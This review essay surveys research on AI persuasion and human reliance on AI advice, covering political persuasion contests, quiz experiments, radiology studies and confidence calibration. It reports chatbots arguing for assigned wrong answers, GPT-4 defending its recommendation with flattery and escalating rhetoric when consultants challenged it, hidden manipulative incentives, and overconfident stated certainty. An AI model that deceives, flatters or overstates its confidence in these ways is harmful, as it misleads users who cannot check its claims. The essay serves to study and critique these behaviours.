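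Trust in machines doesn't seem necessary for piling up facts to persuade people. In Science News, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher asked why this tactic should work for chatbots but not for people, and suspected that people see machines as less fallible. But in the contest with the experts, the number of facts predicted success among the human persuaders too, and nobody had told participants which partners were machines, though some may have guessed.

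The AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to give money. In a separate experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised funds for over several years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

The effects faded with time. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single chat about politics therefore probably does little lasting harm. But even a short-lived effect can harm someone choosing a pension fund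 if they sign up while it lasts.

The contest was somewhat unfair to the humans. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. A doctor or a friend might well be more persuasive.

### Confident wording

Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so those studies couldn't measure how many people ended up wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. Their 888 quiz takers answered ten two-option questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader that tried to steer them to an assigned answer, which was randomly chosen to be right or wrong for each question. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned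 money for succeeding. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

| Adviser | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% of questions right. When Claude gave deceptive advice, people got about 45% of questions wrong, which is the over-reliance rate. They would have got about 30% wrong without an adviser, so the bad advice accounts for about 15 of every 45 errors. When Claude's advice was honest on half the questions and deceptive on the other half, its help and harm roughly cancelled out, and people got about 69% right, slightly less than those who worked alone.

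A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. Participants' accuracy was 75.3% when they answered alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. On the questions the two experiments shared, participants followed DeepSeek significantly more often than they followed the human persuaders only when the advice was deceptive. This comparison is less reliable because the human persuaders were from the first experiment.

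Claude's advantage over human persuaders, measured by how often people gave the answer being argued for, started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. The decline was concentrated where Claude was wrong: compliance with its wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its right answers did not fall significantly. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, but the human persuaders did not. People may have noticed the AI was wrong about something they knew and then discounted what it told them. After questions on which people stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Both models also repeated their rhetorical habits more than the human persuaders did, which may have become tiresome, but boredom alone should have reduced compliance with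 right and wrong answers equally.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded partly because they sounded certain. They counted "maximisers", words such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used these at a higher rate than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of them got more compliance. A statistical breakdown attributed about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead to its use of maximisers.

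That is a small share, and it comes from a correlation, because nobody randomly varied how certain the messages sounded. DeepSeek used maximisers even more than Claude but was less persuasive. In the later contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI models used fewer maximisers than their human rivals and still won. Emphatic vocabulary looks more like a habit of particular models than a general source of their influence. But a count of emphatic words is a crude measure of conviction and would miss the assurance that a precise figure conveys. Length may also have mattered, since Claude wrote about 70 words per chat in the quiz and the humans only 14, although word count had no significant effect once Liu and colleagues considered all the language measures together.

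### Arguing back when challenged

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and three colleagues, examines what happened when professionals who doubted a chatbot's recommendation asked it to justify its answer. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's output, and classified the tactics in its replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives a total of 244 consultants, so the 72 were presumably the ones who pushed back.

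The replies escalated in three stages. At first, GPT-4 restated its recommendation more forcefully and added supporting statistics. When consultants pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, but the recommendation did not change. If consultants persisted, the replies used a growing range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The model might apologise for an error while presenting it as minor, set out elaborate calculations, or tell a consultant that their assessment was correct and still recommend the same brand.

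The first stage looks like the volume effect again. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the model flooding users with data and analyses they had not requested. A consultant who questions one figure and gets ten more in reply has more to check in the same amount of time.

The study provides much less evidence of how far these replies changed anyone's mind. It traces what GPT-4 wrote when challenged, and Walsh gives no count of consultants who abandoned a right answer because of it. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model dated from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. He adds that a model told to "validate" its answer will naturally defend it, as a student might defend an essay. This is a fair point about exchanges in which a consultant asked for further justification, because the model was supplying the one-sided arguments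 it had been asked for. It is less persuasive for cases where a consultant had pointed out an actual inconsistency.

Despite these objections, asking a chatbot whether it is sure remains a poor way to check its answer, because the user mostly learns how well it can argue. A model that backs down whenever it is challenged is no better as a check, because it would also back down when the user is wrong. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which avoids both problems.

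### Hidden incentives and psychological tactics

Lists of manipulative tactics may offer something more specific to look for. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) has one of the most complete lists, with 17 tactics in three groups.

| Family | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Emotion | Fear or threat; guilt; shame; flattery; moral outrage; hope; pity or empathy; gaslighting (making users doubt their own perception) |
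| Attention and thinking | Presenting one option as the default; framing outcomes as gains or losses; scarcity; asking for a small commitment first |
| Social norms | Fear of what peers will think; authority; popularity; group loyalty; association with high-status people |

They paired these with five hidden incentives that a chatbot's owner might have: making users dependent on the chatbot, putting productivity above users' wellbeing, extracting their data, selling them things, and shaping their beliefs. Each incentive had a harmful and a benign version. For example, a user who complained of loneliness might get a chatbot that tried to become their only confidant, or one that gave supportive advice without undermining their independence.

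In the experiment, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive. However, ratings changed in both directions, by almost 16 points on average, and the median change was close to zero.

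Shen and colleagues then ran the conversations through automated tools that detect manipulation. The tools' scores for manipulative tactics and deceptive language had essentially no relation to how far people's ratings moved. Only a general persuasiveness score was related to this movement, and weakly (a correlation of 0.14). This could mean that tactics don't work, which would fit what Sabour and colleagues found with their list of strategies, or that the detectors are poor. Two trained people who labelled the tactics in a sample of replies agreed only 55% of the time, which would blur any true relation between tactics and belief. Some of the movement in the ratings was surely noise, too. Single tactics can also matter in some settings. Flattery, for example, was the most successful strategy in an experiment by Jones and colleagues that a later section covers.

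### Tailoring the advice to the person

In *The levers of political persuasion*, personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive, although many people's main worry about AI persuasion is that a chatbot will use what it knows about them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods, including giving the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and training it on data about age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%, and no method added more than one point.

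Shen and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot had a profile of the user's personality, values and life goals. Their doubled odds come from pooling the personalised and generic chatbots, so the result concerns hidden incentives and isn't evidence for personalisation. When they asked other AI models to predict how far each person's belief would shift, adding the profile made little consistent difference to the predictions.

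*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports a much stronger result. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three real but anonymised drug-company shares as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4 and then rank the shares again. They had chosen shares that an investor could reasonably put in any order. They assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in rotation and told it to argue for that ranking as its own judgement.

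They then separated two kinds of personalisation that earlier work had mostly bundled together. Style-based personalisation matched the AI's manner to the user's personality, so that a talkative extravert got a lively partner. Context-based personalisation connected the arguments to the user's life, and each reply had to mention at least one fact such as their job, age or income. To measure influence, they added up how many places apart each share stood in the two rankings:

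distance = Σ |place in the user's ranking − place in the AI's ranking|

If the AI argues for A, B, C and the user starts with B, A, C, the distance between their rankings is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the user ends with A, B, C, they have moved 2 towards the AI.

Matching the style had no reliable effect on the rankings. When the AI used the person's circumstances, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking doubled (95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). People noticed the personalisation and said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. A company that tracked only customer ratings would therefore miss the change.

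These results conflict less than they seem to. The 0.43-point shift is an average movement on an opinion scale, while 59.2% is the percentage of people who changed a ranking. When three options are nearly tied, a small influence can change their ranking, and Rahman and colleagues chose shares that were nearly tied. The personal information in their study was also more relevant. A person's age and income directly affect how much investment risk makes sense for them, but have little to do with whether a country should change its voting system. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), a review, uses the source and type of personal information as one of the main ways to classify such studies, which seems right given these results.

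Calling a chatbot "generic" can also mislead, because people reveal a lot about themselves when they ask for advice, and a chatbot without a profile can respond to all of it. In the shares experiment, even the unpersonalised AI had each person's first ranking and their reasons. Studies of personalisation therefore measure what a profile adds to an adviser that is already adapting. Also, 240 people is a small sample compared with 76,977, and a first result of this size often shrinks when someone repeats the experiment.

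A good financial adviser should use a client's circumstances, but this AI had a fixed ranking before it knew anything about the client, and then found reasons in the client's life to support it. It could have told someone else with the same job, age and income that those facts favoured the opposite order. Users would find this hard to tell apart from advice that started with their needs.

### Is persuasion by facts a good sign?

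In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford welcomed the finding that facts work best. He argued that chatbots persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making a case, and that the tricks from psychology textbooks add little. He also argued that people have had books full of lies for thousands of years without losing the ability to reason. He expects people to learn to trust models less if they push falsehoods, and voters to hear from the other side as well during an election.

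Stafford is right that this finding is better news than a discovery that guilt or flattery moves everyone, but the accuracy figures weaken the rest of his argument. The number of claims predicted persuasion, and false claims seemed to count about as much as true ones. With GPT-4o in its fact-heavy mode, 38% of the claims were inaccurate. People persuaded by inaccurate claims are responding to the appearance of evidence. Stafford acknowledges the problem in a side note and compares it to "bullshit" in the philosophers' sense, speech that is indifferent to the truth.

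True claims can mislead as well. A listener who can't check anything may reasonably think that a position with thirty facts behind it is stronger than one with three. That inference works only if better positions come with more facts. In these experiments, the researchers decided which side the AI would take, and it could produce dozens of claims for either one. The number of claims therefore reflected how fast the model could write and was very weak evidence of which side was right.

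The quiz offers some support for Stafford's prediction that trust will wear away, since people followed the AI's wrong answers less and less. But they sometimes knew the quiz answers themselves. In the political conversations, they mostly lacked that knowledge, and the proportion of falsehoods barely affected their suspicion that someone was making things up. People are unlikely to grow distrustful because of errors they don't notice.

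Developers can make a persuasive AI adviser more accurate without making it less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate 9,000 of their most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. But pressure from users probably won't make developers do this, since users can barely tell when an adviser is more accurate.

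## Do people give AI advice too much weight or too little?

Users have to decide how much to follow an AI adviser even when they can barely tell how accurate it is. Some experiments suggest that people discount AI advice, and others suggest that they accept it uncritically. To compare these results, researchers need a standard for how much a piece of advice should have changed someone's judgment.

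### How far advice should move a belief

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a person should hold after seeing new evidence. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds describe the user's belief before and after the advice. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the adviser would give this advice if the answer were right, divided by the probability that it would give it if the answer were wrong.

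Suppose a user is 60% sure that the answer is A rather than B, so the odds on A are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An adviser that is right 80% of the time says B. It would say B 20% of the time if A were right and 80% if B were right, so the likelihood ratio for A is 0.25. The odds on A fall to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, or a probability of about 27%.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the user's actual move can be expressed as a share of the move that the advice justified:

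| Belief in A after the advice | Share of the advice's weight used |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 27% | 100% |
| 10% | 188% |

If the adviser would say B whatever the truth, the likelihood ratio is 1, so belief in A should stay at 60%. The chatbot in the fund experiment was this kind of adviser, because the researchers had picked its recommendation at random. Its messages might still contain useful facts, such as a fund's fee, but the recommendation deserved no weight.

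Users seldom know which kind of adviser they have. Suppose this user thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest and 80% accurate or to have been paid for by someone who wants it to say B. It would then say B with probability 0.9 if B were right and 0.6 if A were right. Hearing B should therefore multiply the odds on A by two thirds, from 1.5 to 1, which lowers belief in A only to 50%. This is the right update given the user's suspicion, though the user would seem to waste 71% of the advice if the adviser were assumed to be honest. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) makes the general point that when people don't know how an adviser produces its answers (its "data-generating process"), researchers must make assumptions about those people's beliefs to get a single Bayesian benchmark.

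A high rate of over-reliance doesn't prove over-weighting either. The user in the first example should favour B whenever the adviser says B, so even a user who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would have an over-reliance rate of 100%.

### Radiologists who under-used a better AI

The most careful evidence that people give AI advice too little weight comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge how likely it was that patients had particular chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's estimated probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five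 chest specialists.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

To find out why, the researchers put weights into Bayes' rule:

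log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1. If b is larger than d, the person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation bias. If b is smaller, the person gives the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect. The radiologists showed automation neglect, since in the best-fitting model d was close to 1 and b was smaller.

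Giving the AI's advice too little weight can't alone explain why the AI failed to help, because a person who adjusts their estimate too little in the right direction still becomes more accurate. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%. The AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, so it adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 30%. If the radiologist mistakes the estimate for new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, Bayes' rule would take them to 56%. Giving that evidence only half its weight would still take them to 43%. The radiologist would then have moved too far, even though they gave the AI less weight than their own understanding of it called for.

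The radiologists don't seem to have neglected the AI's advice because they openly distrusted it. They had read about its track record and looked at 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed thought it inaccurate. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. However, the AI gave only probabilities, without arguing for a diagnosis, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that gives many reasons for one.

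### Missed help in quizzes and discounted forecasts

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players in competitive tournaments. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random. Teams that were wrong at first missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities, and teams that were right at first switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time.

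So missed help was more common than misleading help, but both were rare. The players still relied on the AI often. In about half the cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in their own, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

The study's rate of missed help was much higher, at 64.5%, when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports an existing view. The benchmark suggests that these teams may have been acting reasonably. If the user who is 60% sure of A hears from two equally accurate, independent advisers, one saying A and the other B, their advice cancels out. The user should remain 60% sure of A and keep that answer. A team in that position looks stubborn only because the rate is calculated from cases in which the team's first answer was wrong.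 The 64.5% figure therefore can't show whether teams were stubborn, though some may have been.

Investors seem a little less willing to follow forecasts that involve AI. In the largest of four experiments in *Man vs. Machine* by Stradi and Verdickt (2024), 1,800 Americans predicted the one-year return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They then predicted again after reading the same 5% forecast, attributed either to Goldman Sachs analysts, to the analysts working with AI, or to an AI model alone.

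People who thought the forecast came from human analysts closed about 52% of the gap between their own prediction and the forecast. When the analysts had used AI, people closed about 5 percentage points less of the gap. For example, if the forecast was 5%, an investor who had expected 10% would revise to about 7.4% if it came from analysts alone and 7.7% if the analysts had used AI. This small difference was no longer significant at the 5% level once the researchers included all their control variables. The forecast from AI alone did not have a significantly smaller effect than the analysts' forecast, although people rated it the least credible of the three.

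Even if investors did give the AI-assisted forecast less weight than a human one, they may not have given it too little. Nobody knows how much weight a bank's forecast of next year's share prices deserves, and perhaps the investors should have given all three versions less.

### Following advice without asking how good it is

Wrong suggestions from an AI can make radiologists much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their rate still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

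Some of that damage is to be expected when people trust an adviser that is usually right. But an adviser that is wrong in 30% of cases hardly deserves so much deference from specialists, though those who expected a good system were presumably slow to notice how often it erred. The result need not contradict the chest X-ray study, because people can give an adviser too little weight on average and still make serious mistakes by following it when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to a real AI's estimates across all sorts of cases, while Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happens when the advice is wrong.

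*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) uses a laboratory game to test more directly whether people weigh advice according to the adviser's quality. In the game, 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. Their advisers were simple computer programs, not AI. Each adviser was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right only half the time. Participants got free advice before the first guess and could buy more from the same adviser before the second.

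On the first guess, an adviser is right 75% of the time on average, so people should follow it even when it says blue. But a blue recommendation is also evidence that the adviser is defective. With seven green balls, a perfect adviser says blue 30% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. One blue recommendation therefore lowers the chance that the adviser is perfect from 50% to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%, and its expected accuracy to about 69%. Always guessing green is right 70% of the time, so a second recommendation from that adviser is no longer worth buying.

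Participants didn't behave this way. The adviser's first recommendation didn't affect how often they bought its advice again or how often they followed it. About half never changed their view of the adviser's quality. They followed recommendations of green, the more likely colour, more often than recommendations of blue, so they weren't obeying blindly. They used the advice to judge the ball's colour but mostly didn't reassess the adviser.

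The mistake made very little difference here, because 69% and 70% are almost the same. The same habit would do more harm with a persuasive adviser that keeps recommending unlikely things. Each unlikely recommendation should make the user more suspicious of the next, but a user who never makes that inference will keep giving every recommendation full weight.

### Deference on moral questions

Bayes' rule offers little help on moral questions, because nobody can look up how often an adviser is right. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) instead asked why people change their minds. People who weigh an adviser's reasons can learn from them even if the adviser is unreliable. Deferring means accepting the conclusion because of who or what gave it, and many philosophers think this is a poor way to form moral beliefs, since it does nothing for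 the person's own understanding.

The researchers studied everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others, such as whether to take the last slice of pizza. In the first study, all participants read advice written by a language model, but some were told that a human philosopher had written it. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy, but the AI's advice persuaded them just as much. In the second study, participants interacted with a real language model that first gave either sensible or inappropriate advice on other matters. The quality of that earlier advice had no detectable effect on how much the model's later advice persuaded them.

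The third study varied the reasons given for the advice. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, and obviously absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

That conclusion is plausible, but the third study allows another explanation. Most adults already know the arguments for sharing pizza, so a recommendation to share, even without reasons, may remind them of those arguments and persuade them that way. This would also explain why giving reasons added nothing here, while factual claims mattered so much in the political conversations, where people knew far less about the subject.

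### What decides the direction

Psychologists call reluctance to use an algorithm's advice *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst and colleagues showed it in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues introduced the term *algorithm appreciation* for the opposite tendency, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. The same person may well show both, depending on the situation.

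Labelling advice as AI seems to change what people say about it more than how much they follow it. The investors found the AI's forecast less credible but followed it about as much, and the moral advice showed the same pattern. In a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, also summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice made people significantly less accurate under either label. Surveys that ask people whether they trust AI are therefore a poor guide to how much it will influence them.

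Expertise has a clearer effect, at least on average. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which experts tended to discount even superior advice while novices followed poor advice. Logg and colleagues, for example, found that professional forecasters relied less on algorithms than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Similarly, one of the strongest quiz teams missed out on the most help, and one of the weakest was misled the most. The effect seems to depend on how expert people *feel*, since those who feel capable are less willing to defer.

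Knowing that someone is an expert is not enough to predict how they will respond to AI advice. Very experienced readers in the mammogram study did far worse when the AI was wrong. Yu and colleagues reanalysed the chest X-ray data and could not use radiologists' characteristics or unaided performance to predict which of them the AI would help.

How much weight people give AI advice also depends on whether it agrees with their first answer. Kovach and colleagues showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimates. On average, the estimates moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's answer. When the AI agreed with a view participants already held strongly, they barely changed their estimates, which is sensible because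 they had little room to move. When it contradicted a strong view, they moved further than people who had been unsure.

Under Bayes' rule, contradicting advice should change people's beliefs less when they are sure than when they are unsure, but participants showed the opposite pattern. If an adviser that is right 80% of the time contradicts someone who is 95% sure, their belief should fall by about 12 points, to 83%. If it advises someone who leans neither way, their belief should move by 30 points, from 50% to either 20% or 80%. So people appear to give contradicting advice too much weight when they are sure, relative to the weight they give it when they are unsure. Giving participants details of the AI's accuracy didn't remove this pattern.

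That seems at odds with reports of experts who dismiss advice that contradicts them. The task may explain the difference. People can easily give up a strong view about a stranger's age, because they have no reputation to protect and a glance at a photograph is weak evidence. A radiologist's diagnosis is harder to give up because it rests on years of training. When people have no view on a question, they take nearly all the advice they get, as the quiz teams did.

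### Why discouraging trust can backfire

Some people give AI advice too much weight and others too little, so a remedy that lowers everyone's trust will help some and hurt others. Suppose the adviser is honest and right 80% of the time, and a general warning about AI makes everyone halve the weight they give its advice. A user who gave the advice 188% of the weight it deserved would now give it 94% and end up 29% sure of A, close to the correct 27%. A user who gave it 29% of the weight it deserved would now give it about 15%. This user would go from 50% to 55% sure of A and would choose it, although B has a 73% chance of being right.

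A randomised experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues shows that one design can push two groups in opposite directions. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI. For some, the AI advised on every decision. For others, it withheld advice on some decisions and told them that it would advise selectively. Designers often propose selective advice so that an AI stays silent when it might be wrong, but the researchers chose the silent cases at random, so the advice was equally good in both conditions.

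When the AI sometimes gave no advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they did receive, while others tended to accept less. The researchers suggest that confident users find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment and welcome the break, while less confident users lose help they were counting on. All the advice in this experiment was sound, so less confident users lost out by accepting less of it.

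Withholding advice can also replace one kind of error with another. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when an AI withheld some of its predictions from clinicians, automation bias did less harm, but the clinicians missed disease more often (false negatives).

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's estimates with their own, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's answer. In an interview with Radiology Today, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, also argued for dividing the work, saying that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount valid findings.

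Dividing the work makes sense for an AI whose accuracy a hospital has measured. It would be a bad way to handle an adviser with a conflict of interest, because a user who might have refused the advice would no longer be making the decision. Users who give all AI advice little weight miss some of the benefit of an honest adviser, but they also have some protection from a dishonest one. Telling people to trust AI more would remove that protection, and telling them to trust it less would lead them to reject good advice, so they need some way to give an honest adviser more weight than one with a conflict of interest.

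## How do the adviser's confidence and the user's own confidence distort the response?

An adviser's stated confidence could show users how much weight each piece of advice deserves. If the adviser is well calibrated, a user can accept the confident answers and check the doubtful ones.

Three different errors can lead a user to wrongly reject an adviser's answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right on 60% of such questions and the adviser on 70%, and the two disagree. The user should normally switch. But the adviser may understate its confidence and claim only 55%, or the user may wrongly feel 80% sure. Or the adviser may say it is "fairly sure", meaning 70%, and the user may take that to mean 55%. In each case the user keeps the answer that is less likely to be right, so counting wrong decisions isn't enough to identify the error, and each error needs a different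 remedy. A developer can correct an adviser's figures, but correcting users' confidence in their own answers takes something like practice with feedback.

### An adviser that misstates its certainty

The quiz experiment with Claude did not vary how certain the AI sounded, so it could not show whether sounding certain persuades people by itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the confidence percentage shown beside each AI recommendation. They asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task on which people working alone were right 65.1% of the time. The "AI" was a prepared set of answers, 70% of them right in every group. Only the displayed confidence differed between groups, averaging 60%, 70% or 80%.

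Participants practised on ten photos without learning the right answers. Only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 26.2% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. This isn't surprising, because they could compare the AI only with their own guesses. Even someone who knew the right answers would struggle to tell 70% accuracy from 80% in ten cases, since the expected difference is one photo.

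In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also gave them the right answer after each practice photo and, at the end, the AI's overall accuracy. The figures below come from 30 further photos, shown without feedback. "Misuse" means following wrong advice and "disuse" means rejecting right advice.

| AI's average confidence (accuracy always 70%) | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy (points) |
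|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, users not told | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70%, users not told | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80%, users not told | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60%, users told | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70%, users told | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80%, users told | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

When users didn't know that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, overconfidence increased misuse and underconfidence increased disuse. Each reduced users' accuracy gain from 12 points to about 7. The misuse and disuse rates are useful for comparing groups, but they can't be the same as over-reliance and under-reliance. Someone who ended up wrong after 73% of right recommendations would have scored at most 49% overall, but these participants started at about 65% and improved.

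Telling users about the problem raised the share who recognised which kind of AI they had to about three quarters. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell by nearly 10 points, but disuse rose by 7, and the gain in accuracy was not significantly larger than before. With the underconfident AI, telling users made no significant difference to any of the outcomes in the table.

In the second result, people who were told that the AI was more accurate than its stated confidence implied trusted its predictions less than people who had not been told. This is odd, because the information should have made them follow it more. Seeing the AI make mistakes during practice can't fully explain the drop, since users of the well-calibrated AI also saw mistakes and their trust did not fall significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by social rules, and so see overconfidence as arrogance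 and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The wording of the notice may also have contributed to the overcorrection. To explain overconfidence, it described an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Because the researchers combined the notice with feedback and compared two separate experiments, we can't tell what effect the notice had on its own. Longer experience with feedback might work better, which the next section examines.

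Simulating the AI allows a controlled comparison but limits what it shows. "Well calibrated" here meant only that average confidence equalled average accuracy, a weaker standard than calibration at each level of confidence. The miscalibration was also milder than in some real systems. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

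*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) supports the main result. People accepted recommendations more often when the AI expressed high confidence, even if the advice was wrong, and low or miscalibrated confidence made them reject accurate suggestions. They also rated the AI as more useful when its confidence was high, which gives a company that tracks customer ratings a reason to make its adviser sound sure. Good calibration raised the ratings too, so the company also has a reason to match its adviser's confidence to its accuracy.

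### Users who misjudge their own answers

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether people who think too highly of their own answers ignore good advice. They gave 249 people difficult logic questions in batches of six, with help from an AI that was set up to be right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help.

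In the first batch, people who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged themselves accurately. When their own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the rates were 27% and 58%. People who overrated themselves got 45% of their final answers right, compared with 61% for those who judged themselves accurately.

He et al. conclude that inflated self-assessment leads to under-reliance, but under-reliance could also partly explain why people appeared to overrate themselves. They sorted people by subtracting the actual score from the estimated score on the same six questions. For example, two people might both guess that they got four right, but one rejects two good suggestions and scores three, while the other accepts them and scores five. This method would class the first as overrating themselves and the second as underrating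 themselves, even though they differed only in their reliance on the suggestions.

The same problem affects the results of a tutorial that He and colleagues designed as a remedy. It gave people four questions with the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. On the next six questions, people who had overrated themselves improved from 46% to 51%, which was not statistically significant, while people who had underrated themselves fell significantly, from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial made the second group feel superior to the AI. But even without a tutorial, groups selected partly for unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average next time. Comparing people randomly assigned to have the tutorial or not avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

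Ma and colleagues tried to correct people's confidence in each answer they gave. In their income-prediction task, people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly were more likely both to over-rely and to under-rely on the AI, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.40. They then tested three interventions on 241 people who worked without an AI, and tested one of those interventions in a further experiment with an AI adviser.

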